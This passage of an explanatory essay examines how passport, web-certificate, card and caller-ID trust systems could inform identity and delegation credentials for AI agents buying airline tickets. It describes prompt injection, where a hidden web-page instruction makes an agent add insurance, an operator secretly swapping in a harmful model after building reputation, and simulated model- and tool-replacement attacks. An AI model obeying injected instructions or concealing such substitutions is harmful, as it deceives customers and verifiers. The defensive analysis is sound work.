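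Google chose to remove Symantec gradually. Immediate removal would have forced website owners to find new suppliers in a hurry, and users would have seen so many warnings that they might have learned to ignore them. Some older devices also recognised few authorities besides Symantec's. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) said that Chrome would drop Symantec's oldest certificates in April 2018 and nearly all the rest in October 2018, 21 months after the public complaint that started the investigation. Symantec meanwhile arranged to sell its certificate business to DigiCert.

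In 2024 Google used a gentler method against Entrust, another well-known authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome would reject certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024 but still accept older ones until they expired. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) blamed the company's misreading of the Forum's rules and described its errors in correcting this as "non-security related".

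Airlines that accepted agent credentials could face a similar choice after a scandal at an issuer. If that issuer had vouched for a third of all agents, an airline might keep accepting its credentials because the lost bookings would cost more than the fraud. Refusing only new credentials would be less disruptive, but the issuer's old records would have to be reliable. DigiNotar's records were not, so Mozilla could not have separated its good certificates from the bad.

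### How certificates became free and automatic

For years, many website owners did without certificates because of the cost and the work involved. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, began issuing free ones in September 2015. It uses a standard procedure called ACME, which in its most common form has four steps:

1. Software on the website's server creates a key pair and requests a certificate for its domain.
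2. Let's Encrypt sends back a random value.
3. The software places this value at an agreed address on the website.
4. Let's Encrypt fetches it from there and, if it is correct, issues the certificate.

Let's Encrypt can issue a certificate without an employee looking at the request. *10 years* (2025), by Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that the service often issues ten million certificates a day. The share of web connections that use encryption rose from below 30 percent to about 80 percent in roughly five years. Let's Encrypt deserves much of the credit, though browser makers also pushed website owners by marking unencrypted pages as insecure.

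A new certificate authority is not in any root store, so Let's Encrypt had IdenTrust, an established commercial authority, sign its certificate. Browsers that trusted IdenTrust therefore trusted Let's Encrypt too. IdenTrust was also one of five initial sponsors, along with Mozilla, Cisco, Akamai and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A new issuer of agent credentials could start the same way if an established issuer were willing to help a competitor that offered its credentials for free.

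Let's Encrypt can issue certificates for free because it checks only that the holder of a key controls a domain, which software can test in seconds. It could check B's domain the same way, but the certificate would not show D that B is a real company.

Automation has also allowed the industry to shorten the life of certificates. Helme's *shorter certificates are coming* reports that the maximum fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, certificate authorities will eventually have to repeat the check on a domain if the last one is more than ten days old. The Forum's main argument is that a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue, and that description becomes less reliable with time. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* (2026), its certificates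 last 90 days by default, which will fall to 45 by February 2028, with an option of six days.

B cannot simply give its assistant a web certificate to show to D. These certificates authenticate servers, but an agent that contacts D's booking system is a client, the party that opens the connection. Some authorities used to issue certificates for both purposes, but from March 2027 Google will require new certificates under Chrome's root store to be for servers only. Let's Encrypt planned to end its client certificates in July 2026 (Let's Encrypt, 2026). A web certificate can still help indirectly, by letting D confirm that the agents' keys on B's website came from B's domain.

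### Payment cards and the cost of skipping a check

Card networks use a chain of signatures much like the one for passports. A network such as Visa or Mastercard signs each bank's key, the bank signs data on the card's chip, and the shop's terminal has the network's public key. But the networks rely at least as heavily on contracts. Networks admit banks, banks admit shops and cardholders, and the contracts pass the network's rules down to everybody. A bank that drops a shop for fraud can add it to a database that other banks check, and the shop may then be unable to take cards for years.

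The rules also settle who loses money when a check fails. In October 2015 the main networks changed them for counterfeit cards in American shops:

- if the genuine card had a chip but the shop could not read chips, the loss moved to the shop's bank, which would normally charge the shop;
- if the shop could read chips but the customer's bank had issued a card without one, the customer's bank paid.

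The party that had skipped the better check therefore bore the loss. No law required American shops to buy chip readers, but Visa reported that the number of merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from fewer than 400,000 to more than three million in three years. It also reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip readers had fallen by more than three-quarters. Some criminals moved to online fraud, where they need only the card's details.

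Online, the seller usually bears the loss from a stolen card. The seller can generally shift this loss to the customer's bank by using 3-D Secure, in which the bank authenticates the customer before the payment. A comparable rule for agents would give D a strong reason to check credentials. If D sold a $900 ticket to an impostor without checking, D would lose the money, but if D had checked and the issuer had vouched for the impostor, the issuer would pay.

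Such a rule works only if both D and the issuer have agreed to it. ICAO has no equivalent, and a state that carelessly issues a passport doesn't normally compensate the state that admits the wrong person.

### Caller ID and the signer's own opinion

Telephone fraudsters can make almost any number appear on the recipient's screen. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for authenticating caller ID, has the caller's telephone company sign a statement about each call:

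- s = Sign(sk_P, [caller's number, called number, time, grade]), where sk_P is the telephone company's private key.

The recipient's carrier checks the signature before the phone rings. Grade A means the signer knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. Grade B means the signer knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number. Grade C means the signer knows only where the call entered its network.

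In the United States, an industry board oversees who may issue certificates to telephone companies and who may obtain them. The companies take part because they are legally required to. After Congress passed a law against illegal robocalls in 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, required large companies to use STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks by the end of June 2021. The FCC also keeps a database of companies that have filed plans to prevent illegal calls, and other companies must refuse traffic from any company not listed there. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database at once.

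The effect of signatures on unwanted calls is unclear. YouMail, which sells call blocking, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024. Over the same period, complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted telemarketing calls fell by more than half. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because YouMail also counts lawful calls such as appointment reminders. Neither isolates the effect of signatures, since regulators were also prosecuting offenders and telephone companies were blocking more calls. Signatures also get lost when a call crosses older equipment that can't carry them.

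A signature shows where a call came from, not whether anybody wants it. The signer also chooses the grade and earns money from the caller. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice and appeared to come from a local political figure's number. Lingo Telecom had signed the calls with grade A, although the caller had no right to the number. It later agreed to pay the FCC $1 million.

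If B's issuer could choose the trust level for B's assistant, it would have the same reason to set it high. D could treat a high trust level as evidence only if assigning a false one cost the issuer more than it earned from B.

### Mobile driving licences

Some American states issue driving licences that people carry on their phones. To check the state's signature on such a licence, a shop or an airport needs the state's public key. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), whose members are the licensing authorities, collects these keys and publishes them as a signed list. AAMVA's *Mobile Driver License Digital Trust Service* explains that the list follows an international standard from 2021, which also governs how the licences work with the devices that read them.

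This is the closest of these systems to ICAO's Master List, since public bodies issue the licences and an association distributes the keys. As at a border, a verifier can check a document without informing the issuer. Biometric Update's *US states deepen mobile ID rollouts as focus shifts to verification* cites Illinois's Secretary of State, who said that neither the state nor Apple learns when or where someone presents a licence on an iPhone.

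According to AAMVA's *For Relying Parties*, AAMVA makes sure that each key belongs to a real licensing authority and that the authority's programme follows the international standard and AAMVA's own guidelines. AAMVA's slides describe participation as voluntary but compliance as mandatory for any authority that wants its key on the list. ICAO, by contrast, leaves receiving states to judge an issuer's security.

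Membership has grown slowly. AAMVA (2024) named three participating states in June 2024, and AAMVA (2025) announced the seventh in May 2025. When Iowa became the twelfth jurisdiction to join in July 2026, AAMVA (2026) calculated that the list covered more than half of the jurisdictions issuing suitable licences. Oklahoma joined in August (AAMVA, *Oklahoma Joins mDL DTS*, 2026). A shop that used only this list could be unable to authenticate a genuine licence from a state that had not joined. If AAMVA removed a state's key, the state would still issue licences, and the shop could still get the key directly from the state.

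### What private systems copied and what they replaced

| | Passports | Web certificates | Payment cards | Caller ID in the US | Mobile licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues | States and a few other bodies | Authorities, mostly companies | Banks | Telephone companies | State licensing authorities |
| What an issuer can sign for | Its own documents | Any domain | Its own cards | Calls it carries | Its own licences |
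| Who accredits | Each receiving state | Each browser maker | The network | An industry board, under the FCC | AAMVA |
| Who can expel | Each receiving state, for itself | Each browser maker, for its users | The network or a bank | The board or the FCC | AAMVA, from its own list |
| Who usually pays for failure | The deceived state | Users and websites | Often the party that skipped the check | People who receive the calls | The deceived verifier |
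| What made it spread | An international standard with deadlines | Browser warnings and free certificates | Liability rules | A legal mandate | State programmes and a shared list |

The private systems have all reproduced the technical half of the passport system by using signatures that trace back to a short list of keys. On the web, verifiers also decide independently which authorities to trust, as they do with passports, so Google can reject a certificate authority that Microsoft accepts.

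Trust systems run by private bodies have replaced most of the diplomacy that the passport system relies on. Browser makers examine a certificate authority's audits and incident reports, where a passport office would ask an embassy. They can also remove an authority from most people's browsers, which no single state can do to another's passports. Card networks admit and expel members by contract. Telephone companies answer to a regulator, so their system depends as much on the state as on the market. The system run by the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) differs least from the passport model, since its issuers are still public bodies.

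The web also lacks the rule that each issuer signs only for its own people, and public logs can expose a wrongly issued certificate only after it has been issued. An agent scheme could avoid this problem by letting B name its issuer on B's own website, so that D could reject credentials in B's name from anyone else. Website owners can already publish a similar list of the authorities allowed to issue their certificates, but only the authorities have to check it, and browsers don't.

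The market power would be harder to reproduce. Reid and colleagues distinguish federated governance, in which several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, from open environments that have no central authority. A handful of browser makers can impose rules on the issuers for websites, a few card networks can do so for cards, and a regulator can do so for calls. D's booking system has no browser maker to choose issuers for it. A card network could do so, but only for purchases. For everything else, D and other large verifiers would have to agree on a list and be prepared to turn away customers whose issuers were not on it.

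## Tying the credential to its holder

A list of trusted issuers would let a verifier decide whether a credential is genuine, but the verifier would still have to find out whether the software presenting the credential is the software it describes. A border officer has the same problem with a stolen passport, which has a valid signature from a real state but belongs to someone other than the traveller.

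### The face and the copied chip

The photograph in DG2 links a passport to its holder. An automatic gate photographs the traveller, scores how similar the two images are, and opens if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold stops more lookalikes but also turns away more rightful holders. The method works because the passport office and the border can both see the same face, years apart, and because the traveller can't lend that face to anyone.

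A face match doesn't show whether the chip is the original. Lukas Grunwald, a German security consultant, demonstrated this in August 2006 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to RFID Journal's *Industry Group Says E-Passport Clone Poses Little Risk* (2006), he read the chip in his own German passport with an open-source program and wrote the data to an access card. He didn't change the data, so Germany's signature was still valid on the copy.

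Grunwald needed the passport itself, because the key for reading the chip comes from text printed on the data page. EDRi's *Cloning an electronic passport* (2006) describes how a criminal could use the method to carry a booklet with their own name and picture but a chip containing another person's data. An electronic check that read only the chip would accept it.

Randy Vanderhoof, head of the Smart Card Alliance, an industry group, said the copy was like a stolen passport, which fails when an inspector checks the photograph against the traveller. Ari Juels of RSA Laboratories agreed that the demonstration taught nothing new, but said that such a system "relies on a physical identity check for its success". Fox News' *researcher warns of security problems with electronic passports* quotes Grunwald as saying "I can use this card to enter any country", provided that the inspection was automatic.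 The three largely agree that a copied chip is dangerous mainly where nobody compares faces, as in D's booking system, which has no camera or inspector.

### How a chip shows that it is the original

Doc 9303 has two main methods for detecting a copied chip. Both give the chip a private key that never leaves its secure memory. In active authentication, the matching public key is in DG15, so the state's signature protects it along with the other data groups. After passive authentication, the check has three steps:

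1. The reader sends the chip a random number r, eight bytes long.
2. The chip returns s = Sign(sk_chip, r), where sk_chip is its private key.
3. The reader computes Verify(pk_chip, r, s), where pk_chip is the public key from DG15.

Grunwald's card would fail at the second step, because his program could copy only what the chip would send, which didn't include sk_chip. Replaying an old answer wouldn't help either, since r has about 18 billion billion possible values. The reader must also compare the printed machine-readable zone with DG1. Otherwise a criminal could move an original chip into a different booklet.

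Chip authentication uses a key agreement instead of a signature. The chip and the reader each combine their own private key with the other's public key and arrive at the same secret number. With tiny numbers, the calculation looks like this:

- the chip's private key is 3, so its public key is 5³ mod 23 = 10;
- the reader picks a private key of 7 for this one occasion, so its public key is 5⁷ mod 23 = 17;
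- the chip computes 17³ mod 23 = 14, and the reader computes 10⁷ mod 23 = 14.

Both then derive encryption keys from the number 14 and use them for the rest of the conversation. A copy without the private key can't work out the number, so it can't continue. Real keys are far too large for anyone to find by trial.

Active authentication gives the reader a signature that only the chip could have made, which the reader could later show to others. In chip authentication, the reader can calculate the secret number too, so its record of the exchange proves nothing to a third party. ICAO treats this as an advantage of chip authentication. D would probably prefer a signature, because it might later have to show that B's agent had asked for the ticket.

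Both methods are optional, so ICAO says that a successful validation rules out a clone only if the chip supports one of them. *Security Issues with RFID enabled Passports and Government issued eID Documents* (Grunwald, 2010) points out that the index file listing a chip's optional features has no signature, so a forger can leave the anti-cloning feature out of the copy. A passport reader can detect this by checking the signed list of hashes, which still has an entry for DG15. D should likewise refuse any agent that can't answer a challenge with the private key that matches its signed credential.

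### A key without a face

This challenge works almost the same way in software. D sends a fresh random number, and B's assistant signs it with the private key that matches its credential. In a draft standard that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the agent signs the details of each request, including the time and a random number, so a thief who intercepts one request can't reuse it. A copied credential fails without the private key, just as Grunwald's card would fail against active authentication.

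A private key is easier to copy from ordinary software than from a passport chip, because it may be a file that B's administrators can read. Special hardware can prevent copying, but it will still sign for any program with access to it. D's check therefore shows only that something with access to B's key is at the other end. At a border, the officer would next compare the traveller's face with the passport photo.

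An agent's behaviour might seem a possible substitute. Otsuka and colleagues reject it because the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions. They add that anyone can copy an agent without leaving a cryptographic difference between the copies, and that many agents run too briefly to have a lasting session. They conclude that nobody can build agent identity by relaxing or extending the systems designed for people. Their argument rests on four comparisons:

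- **Substrate.** A person has a living body. An agent consists of a model, instructions and credentials, all of which somebody can change.
- **Persistence.** A person stays the same individual through sleep and changes of job. An agent's model may last, but its working context often resets.
- **Verifiability.** A face is a stable reference for a check at any moment. A check on an agent is incomplete, because its behaviour varies and its configuration can change between enrolment and action.
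- **Legal standing.** A person has rights of their own. An agent has no legal personality, so its identity derives from a person or organisation.

Human identity systems assume that the holder has a body, persists over time and is a legal person, so the report predicts that these systems will fail systematically when applied to AI agents.

The argument is convincing about the face, but less so about the rest of the passport system. Signatures and lists of trusted keys also work for holders without bodies, such as companies, websites and the programs that SPIFFE identifies. People can behave unpredictably too, and an officer can't tell from a passport what a traveller will do after leaving the airport.

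More importantly, a traveller's identity, decisions and liability all belong to one person. But with B's assistant, D recognises a key, A's model makes the decisions, and B or C is liable for mistakes. Someone can change the key, the model or the liable party without changing the other two, and D may not notice.

Otsuka and colleagues would replace the yes-or-no credential with a confidence score. Outside systems would compare what an agent declares with what it does and keep updating the score. This could help a verifier with an assistant that has already made 500 ordinary bookings. A passport works well at a first meeting, but the score helps less there because the verifier has no observations of its own yet and would have to rely on someone else's.

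### Four changes to the assistant

Whether a credential stays accurate when the agent changes depends on what it names, which could be A's trained model, B's configuration of that model, one running process, or the role that C has delegated. The table shows whether the credential's statement is still true after each of four changes. It assumes the key is available in every case, so D's signature check always succeeds.

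| The credential names | Someone copies the agent and its key | B replaces the model | A web page alters the instructions | B's employee lends the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | True | False | True | Probably false |
| The configured agent | True | Depends on whether the model is part of the configuration | True | False |
| The running process | False for the copies | True if the process keeps running | True | False |
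| The delegated role | Depends on whether C allowed copies | True, unless C chose the model | True, but the agent no longer keeps to it | False |

Suppose first that someone makes a thousand copies of B's assistant. It may be B, wanting to serve more customers, or it may be a thief. Each copy answers D's challenge correctly, so D sees a thousand connections under one identifier and can't tell which ones B started. B or its cloud provider could compare the connections with its own list of processes. A thousand clones of one passport chip would be much less useful, because the forger would need a thousand people who look like the photo on the chip.

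Otsuka and colleagues warn that copies of an agent could present a single credential hundreds of times to distort votes or reputation scores. At D, the copies might hold every seat on a flight. If each process had its own key, as SPIFFE allows, D could at least tell the copies apart.

Copies also diverge as they work. If C tells one copy to cancel the trip, another may buy the ticket anyway, and both have the same credential. D needs to know which copy is still allowed to spend C's money. Asking which one is the real assistant makes little sense, since both have the same history up to the moment of copying.

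Suppose B replaces A's model with a cheaper model from a rival while C's seat is on hold. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's identity over time depends on properly authorised continuity of its memory, code and unfinished work, and that neither the model nor the software around it is essential. By this standard C still has the same assistant, and the booking can continue. But if the credential names A's model, it is now false. B knows this, and A may see B's requests stop, but D has no sign of the change.

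*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a malicious version, in which an operator registers a valid identifier, builds a good reputation and then secretly switches to a harmful model. An honest operator could test a new model before switching to it. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes combining the agent's own report, an independent model's assessment and a comparison with known correct answers to measure whether behaviour has changed. B could run these checks overnight, but D could hardly do so during a sale.

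A hostile web page is harder to detect. In an attack known as prompt injection, the assistant might, while comparing fares, read a page with a hidden instruction to add expensive insurance. The model, the process, the key and the instructions B wrote are all unchanged, because the hidden text arrives as data. Every statement in the credential therefore remains true. Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering and note that the agent's credentials stay valid throughout.

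B might find the page later in its logs, and C might notice the charge. D could object only if the purchase went beyond what C had allowed. This isn't really a fault in the credential. A traveller deceived by a fraudster also keeps a valid passport, although one web page can mislead thousands of copies of an agent on the same afternoon.

In the last case, an employee of B gives the assistant's key to a friend who runs a ticket-resale program. Nearly everything in the credential is now false, yet D sees valid signatures from B. If the key was a file, B may have no record that anyone copied it, and the employee has no reason to tell B. The friend might not even need a copy, because the resale program could forward D's challenge to B's server, which would sign it and return the answer.

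This kind of sharing is common even without bad intentions. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 45.6 percent of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, secret codes that give a program access to a service. If five of B's programs used the same code, even B might not know which one had bought a ticket.

### Hashes of the model and its instructions

One remedy is to compare what the agent is running with a record of what it should be running. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, B's own certificate authority writes the approved model, the tool list and a hash of the assistant's instructions into the assistant's identity token. Each request includes a signed report of the current setup, which D compares with the token.

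The paper tests the design in a simulation with two organisations. It uses five AI models and 14 kinds of attack, with five variations of each and three repetitions, which makes 75 trials of an attack. Other AI models judged the outcomes. Three of the attacks change the agent but leave its key and certificate alone:

| Attack | Stopped without the comparison | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
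| Replacing a tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| Replacing the agent's instructions | 27% | 100% |

Without the comparison, an attack failed only when the agent's model refused it. Turning on all of the paper's defences, including permission checks, raised the share of attacks stopped from 43 to 84 percent. The defences added about 174 microseconds to each request, too little for speed to be an obstacle.

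The perfect scores hold only under the simulation's limited conditions. The same program measured the agent and checked the result, so nobody could send a false measurement, whereas a dishonest operator could report the approved hashes while running something else. The simulation also checked only the first agent that a request reached, so it would have missed a tampered sub-agent at E. The paper explicitly excludes instructions hidden in data, so the hostile web page would still succeed.

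B also approves its own setup in this design. The hash comparison exposes an intruder's changes to the assistant's instructions, so it protects B's customers and partners from tampering. It gives them little protection from B itself, because B's certificate authority can issue a new token if B decides to use a worse model.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* criticises an earlier design on similar grounds. It calls a model hash "inert metadata" when an outside issuer vouches for it, because an attacker who controls the issuer can have a replaced model approved again. The paper instead proposes a behavioural fingerprint, which would detect a changed model from how the agent acts.

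This remedy is the closest to matching a face, and D would have to set a similar threshold. Too strict a threshold could make an honest assistant look like an impostor after an ordinary update by A, while too loose a threshold could let a similar model pass. Even a perfect fingerprint would not distinguish between a thousand copies of the same agent.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) tries to make an agent's private key inseparable from its neural network by calculating the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from the key. A blockchain checks this relation each time the agent's state changes and rejects a substitute network. This method would not suit B's assistant, because its weights come from training and thousands of A's customers share the same model. A thief who copied the private key could presumably also calculate the matching weights.

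### Attestation by hardware

D could believe a measurement more readily if B's software had no control over it. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use such areas to protect cryptographic keys, and that cloud providers rent them out. They also support remote attestation, in which the hardware signs evidence of what it is running:

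1. D sends a fresh random number n.
2. The processor computes a measurement m, a hash of the code and data that it has loaded.
3. The processor signs a report, r = Sign(sk_H, [m, n, pk]), where sk_H is a key in the hardware and pk is the agent's public key.
4. D checks the signature up to the manufacturer's key, checks n, and compares m with the value it expects.

The manufacturer's key is the trust anchor here. Only a few companies, such as Intel and AMD, make these processors, so D would have few anchors to examine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as strong as the hardware's design, the list of expected values and the manufacturer's attestation system.

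If the assistant generates its private key inside the isolated area and the key never leaves, an employee can't copy it for a friend. This gives software much of the protection that active authentication gives a passport chip. The program inside must also refuse to sign for outsiders, or the resale program could still forward D's challenges to it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an operator can run the same code in several isolated areas on different machines, so attestation makes copying more expensive without proving that an agent is unique.

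The measurement can also reveal a replaced model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that ordinary credentials can't do this, because an agent can present a valid identifier and certificate while running a compromised model. Hardware attestation can cover an entire virtual machine, including the model's weights. But if B's assistant sends its questions to A's servers, a measurement of B's machine covers only B's code, so D would need a separate report from A.

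D also has to know what value m should have. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". A measurement identifies known good code only if auditors have examined the source and can rebuild the same program from it. B may not want to publish its source, and D won't want to commission an audit just to sell one ticket. An auditor could sign a list of approved measurements, but D would then have to trust the auditor as another issuer.

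Prompt injection remains possible even with perfect hardware. The processor runs the approved program faithfully, and the approved program reads the hostile page.

### AgentDID's checks of the current state

*AgentDID* adds two checks at the time of interaction. The first is a readiness probe, a small task with new contents each time. In the paper's example, the verifier sends a text and asks the agent to summarise it, look up the date with one tool and calculate the text's hash with another, all within a time limit. The verifier recomputes the hash and uses a language model to judge whether the rest of the answer agrees with the tools' output. A correct answer shows that the agent is online, can follow instructions and can reach its tools. The response time roughly indicates how busy it is.

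The second check compares memories of the conversation:

- the verifier computes h_V = H(x_V), where x_V is its own record of the exchange so far;
- the agent computes h_A = H(x_A) from its record, signs the result and sends it back;
- if h_V = h_A, the two records are almost certainly identical.

This could be useful in a long booking. If B's server restarted halfway through and lost the agreed travel dates, D would find out before taking the payment.

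The paper includes a proof that an attacker has only a negligible chance of passing with a false identity or state, provided that the cryptography and the watermark are secure and the issuers do their work correctly. But the proof defines "ready" in the readiness probe by what an outsider can observe, so any program that has the key and completes the task counts as ready, including the friend's resale program with a different model. The comparison of records covers only what D already knows, so it would miss a hostile page that the assistant read elsewhere. It also shows only that the agent can produce the record, not that the model is using it.

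The evaluation measured speed as well as the cost of registering an identifier. The system ran on one virtual machine with 24 processor cores and used two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Between one and 50 pairs of agents authenticated each other at the same time, and a full check took about 13.5 seconds regardless of the number of pairs. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, mostly waiting for the blockchain, and the probe took about as long, mostly waiting for the language model. Comparing the records took less than a second. With 50 pairs, the system completed 3.25 checks per second.

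Fifty pairs are a small test for a paper about managing the identities of millions of agents, though the steady times are encouraging. D might accept a 13.5-second wait before selling a $900 ticket, but not before answering every fare search. The experiments included no attackers, so they didn't measure how often an impostor would get through. The checks are better suited to testing whether an honest agent is working properly.

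### A number plate for agents

D may not need to solve most of these problems. A car's number plate identifies its registered owner, not the driver, and that is enough for many purposes. An agent credential could likewise identify B and leave B to manage its copies, models and keys. If the resale program used B's key, D would send the bill to B, which would have a good reason to guard the key better. B can do more than D to prevent such mistakes, because it can see its own servers.

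*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI system to a responsible human, and the paper compares it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. Thick identity would separate the agents themselves into lasting units with stable goals. The paper argues that thin identity is essential but insufficient, because people will supervise agents less closely as the agents run for longer. The law would then have to influence agents directly, by fining them or taking away their permissions, and these penalties would work as deterrents only if they fell on the right agent.

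Even thin identity requires some ability to tell agents apart. In the paper's example, a household's AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies to improve the internet connection. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point without permission. One agent in the chain approved the routing, but nobody admits to running it. If its requests had carried an operator's signature, the investigators would have known which operator to question.

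The paper proposes a new kind of company that identifiable people own and AI systems run. Every action on the company's behalf would need its digital certificate. The AI managers would guard this certificate, because anyone who had it could spend the money and computing power they needed for their goals. This gives a key some of the protection that a face has, because lending the key would put those resources at risk. The proposal depends on a prediction about how AI systems will behave, but a simpler version would work for B today. B could link its key to a deposit that D can claim after a bad booking.

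Plates have weaknesses too. Criminals copy them, and an innocent owner then has to show that the car was somewhere else. B would need similar evidence if someone stole its key, so separate identifiers for each process and keys locked in hardware may help B more than D. A plate also wouldn't help if B had no assets, or if D wanted to block a flawed version of A's model.

A number plate also doesn't give the driver permission to charge petrol to the owner's account. Likewise, B's name on a request is no evidence that C agreed to pay for a flight.

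## Proving identity and granting permission

A border officer has a similar gap to fill, because a successful passport check doesn't settle whether the traveller may enter the country.

### Admission is still a national decision

A German passport and a Peruvian one can pass the same checks at the same American airport, but the United States lets most German tourists in without a visa and requires one from Peruvians. The EU, however, lets Peruvians visit the Schengen area for up to 90 days without a visa under a 2016 agreement. Kenya replaced its visas with an electronic travel authorisation in January 2024, and Peruvians must get one before they fly.

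ICAO's directory spared states from exchanging keys in thousands of separate pairs, but nothing similar exists for deciding whom to admit. If each of 193 states sets a policy for the nationals of the other 192, there are 37,056 policies. The Schengen states share some of theirs, and governments negotiate many others in pairs, as the EU and Peru did. Governments consider migration, trade and how the other country treats their own citizens.

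The passport standard therefore removed most of the need for agreements on reading and authenticating documents, but not the need for agreements on admission. It has made some admission agreements easier to reach, because a state can require documents that it knows how to check. The United States, for example, requires an ePassport from everyone who travels under its Visa Waiver Program.

### What stands behind a passport

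Kenya risks less by admitting a Peruvian because it can normally send the traveller back to Peru. Under international law, states are expected to readmit their own nationals, and a passport is good evidence of which state has that duty. Because states don't always comply, US law makes it a condition of the Visa Waiver Program that a country take back its citizens within three weeks of a final removal order. In 2021 the EU tightened its visa rules for Gambians because it thought Gambia wasn't cooperating enough on returns.

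The issuing state also has an interest in protecting its nationals. Its consuls can visit a national who is arrested abroad, and it may bring an international claim against a state that injures one. It can decline to do so, perhaps for political reasons, but the possibility of a claim gives Kenya another reason to treat the Peruvian properly.

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of readmission would be a promise by firm B to cancel a bad booking, cover airline D's loss and stop the assistant from making more bad bookings. The equivalent of consular help would be B's staff objecting when D blocks the assistant by mistake. B might do both to keep its customers, but a certificate with B's name on it doesn't oblige B to do either. An issuer could change this by making such a promise a condition of the credential. D would then learn from the credential both who B is and what B owes it.

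### What the airline needs to know

D wants to sell a ticket and keep the money, so it needs to know whether C authorised this purchase, within what limits, and who pays if something goes wrong. If C tells the bank that the assistant was only supposed to compare prices, D gains little from proof that the request came from B's assistant.

An agent needs none of this to search for fares. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes searching the web, which may need no special authorisation, from reading a user's calendar or buying a flight. Consumers make a similar distinction. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56 percent would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 percent would let one authorise a payment.

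B's identity would be enough if B bought the ticket with its own money and collected the price from C afterwards. Airlines already sell this way through travel agencies accredited by their trade association, IATA. The agency owes the airline for the ticket, so the agency must deal with any customer who denies having ordered it. But an agency must apply for accreditation and show that it is financially sound, and AI agent credentials are supposed to let D deal with firms that have no such relationship with it. When an unknown firm's assistant spends C's money, D needs evidence from C.

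### Passing on permission with OAuth

Websites usually handle this with OAuth. If C has an account with D, the procedure has four steps:

1. B's assistant sends C to D's login page.
2. C logs in and sees what B is asking for, such as permission to make bookings.
3. If C agrees, D's authorisation server gives B an access token, a piece of data that represents the permission.
4. The assistant includes the token in each request, and D checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

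B never learns C's password. The permission is often a short label, such as "bookings:write", that doesn't specify a price or destination. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the token carry such details.

D also needs to see that software is acting for C. In the OpenID Foundation's white paper, South recommends an on-behalf-of flow, in which the token has separate entries for the user and the agent. D's records then show that B's assistant made the booking and that C had delegated it. South finds that OAuth works well within one trust domain, such as a company whose agents use its own tools, but may be inadequate across several. For the booking, C would need an account with D, and B would usually have to register with D beforehand.

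South and colleagues had proposed a more portable version nine months earlier. They want a third party to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the necessary permissions. Their design has three tokens. An identity provider, such as the company whose login C uses, signs one about C. Another describes the agent. C signs the third, the delegation token:

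- d = Sign(sk_C, [H(user token), H(agent token), limits, expiry]), where sk_C is C's private key.

The hashes link the permission to one person and one agent, so no other agent can use it. D can check all this without a contract with B if it trusts the identity provider.

Somebody still has to turn C's wishes into limits that software can enforce. "A return flight to Toronto for no more than $900" leaves open whether the dollars are American or Canadian and whether the price includes a suitcase. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too unreliable as the only control. They suggest that a language model draft a precise rule, that the user review it, and that conventional software enforce it. They did not test how often the model gets the rule wrong or how often users notice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies translating wishes into rules, rather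 than the token format, as the unresolved problem.

If the best fare is $930, the assistant could ask C for approval on another device, and OAuth-based systems have a standard method for this. This method suits an occasional purchase, but South warns that people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading them, and Otsuka and colleagues doubt that it can keep up with agents that work largely on their own.

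### From the customer to the sub-agent

In the booking, B's assistant passes the payment to a sub-agent at provider E, so D needs to trace the sub-agent's authority back to C. Suppose that C, the assistant and the sub-agent each have a key pair:

- C signs a grant, g₁ = Sign(sk_C, [pk_B, L₁]), where pk_B is the assistant's public key and L₁ is the set of things it may do;
- the assistant signs a grant, g₂ = Sign(sk_B, [pk_E, L₂, H(g₁)]), where pk_E is the sub-agent's public key and L₂ is the set of things the sub-agent may do;
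- the sub-agent signs its request to D with sk_E and attaches both grants.

The chain is valid only if L₂ ⊆ L₁, which means that C's grant already allows everything in the assistant's grant. Authority can shrink at each step but never grow. For a fare of $840, the grants might look like this:

| | C's grant to B's assistant | The assistant's grant to E's sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Search, hold and buy | Pay for one held seat |
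| Seller | Any airline | D only |
| Most it may spend | $900 | $840 |
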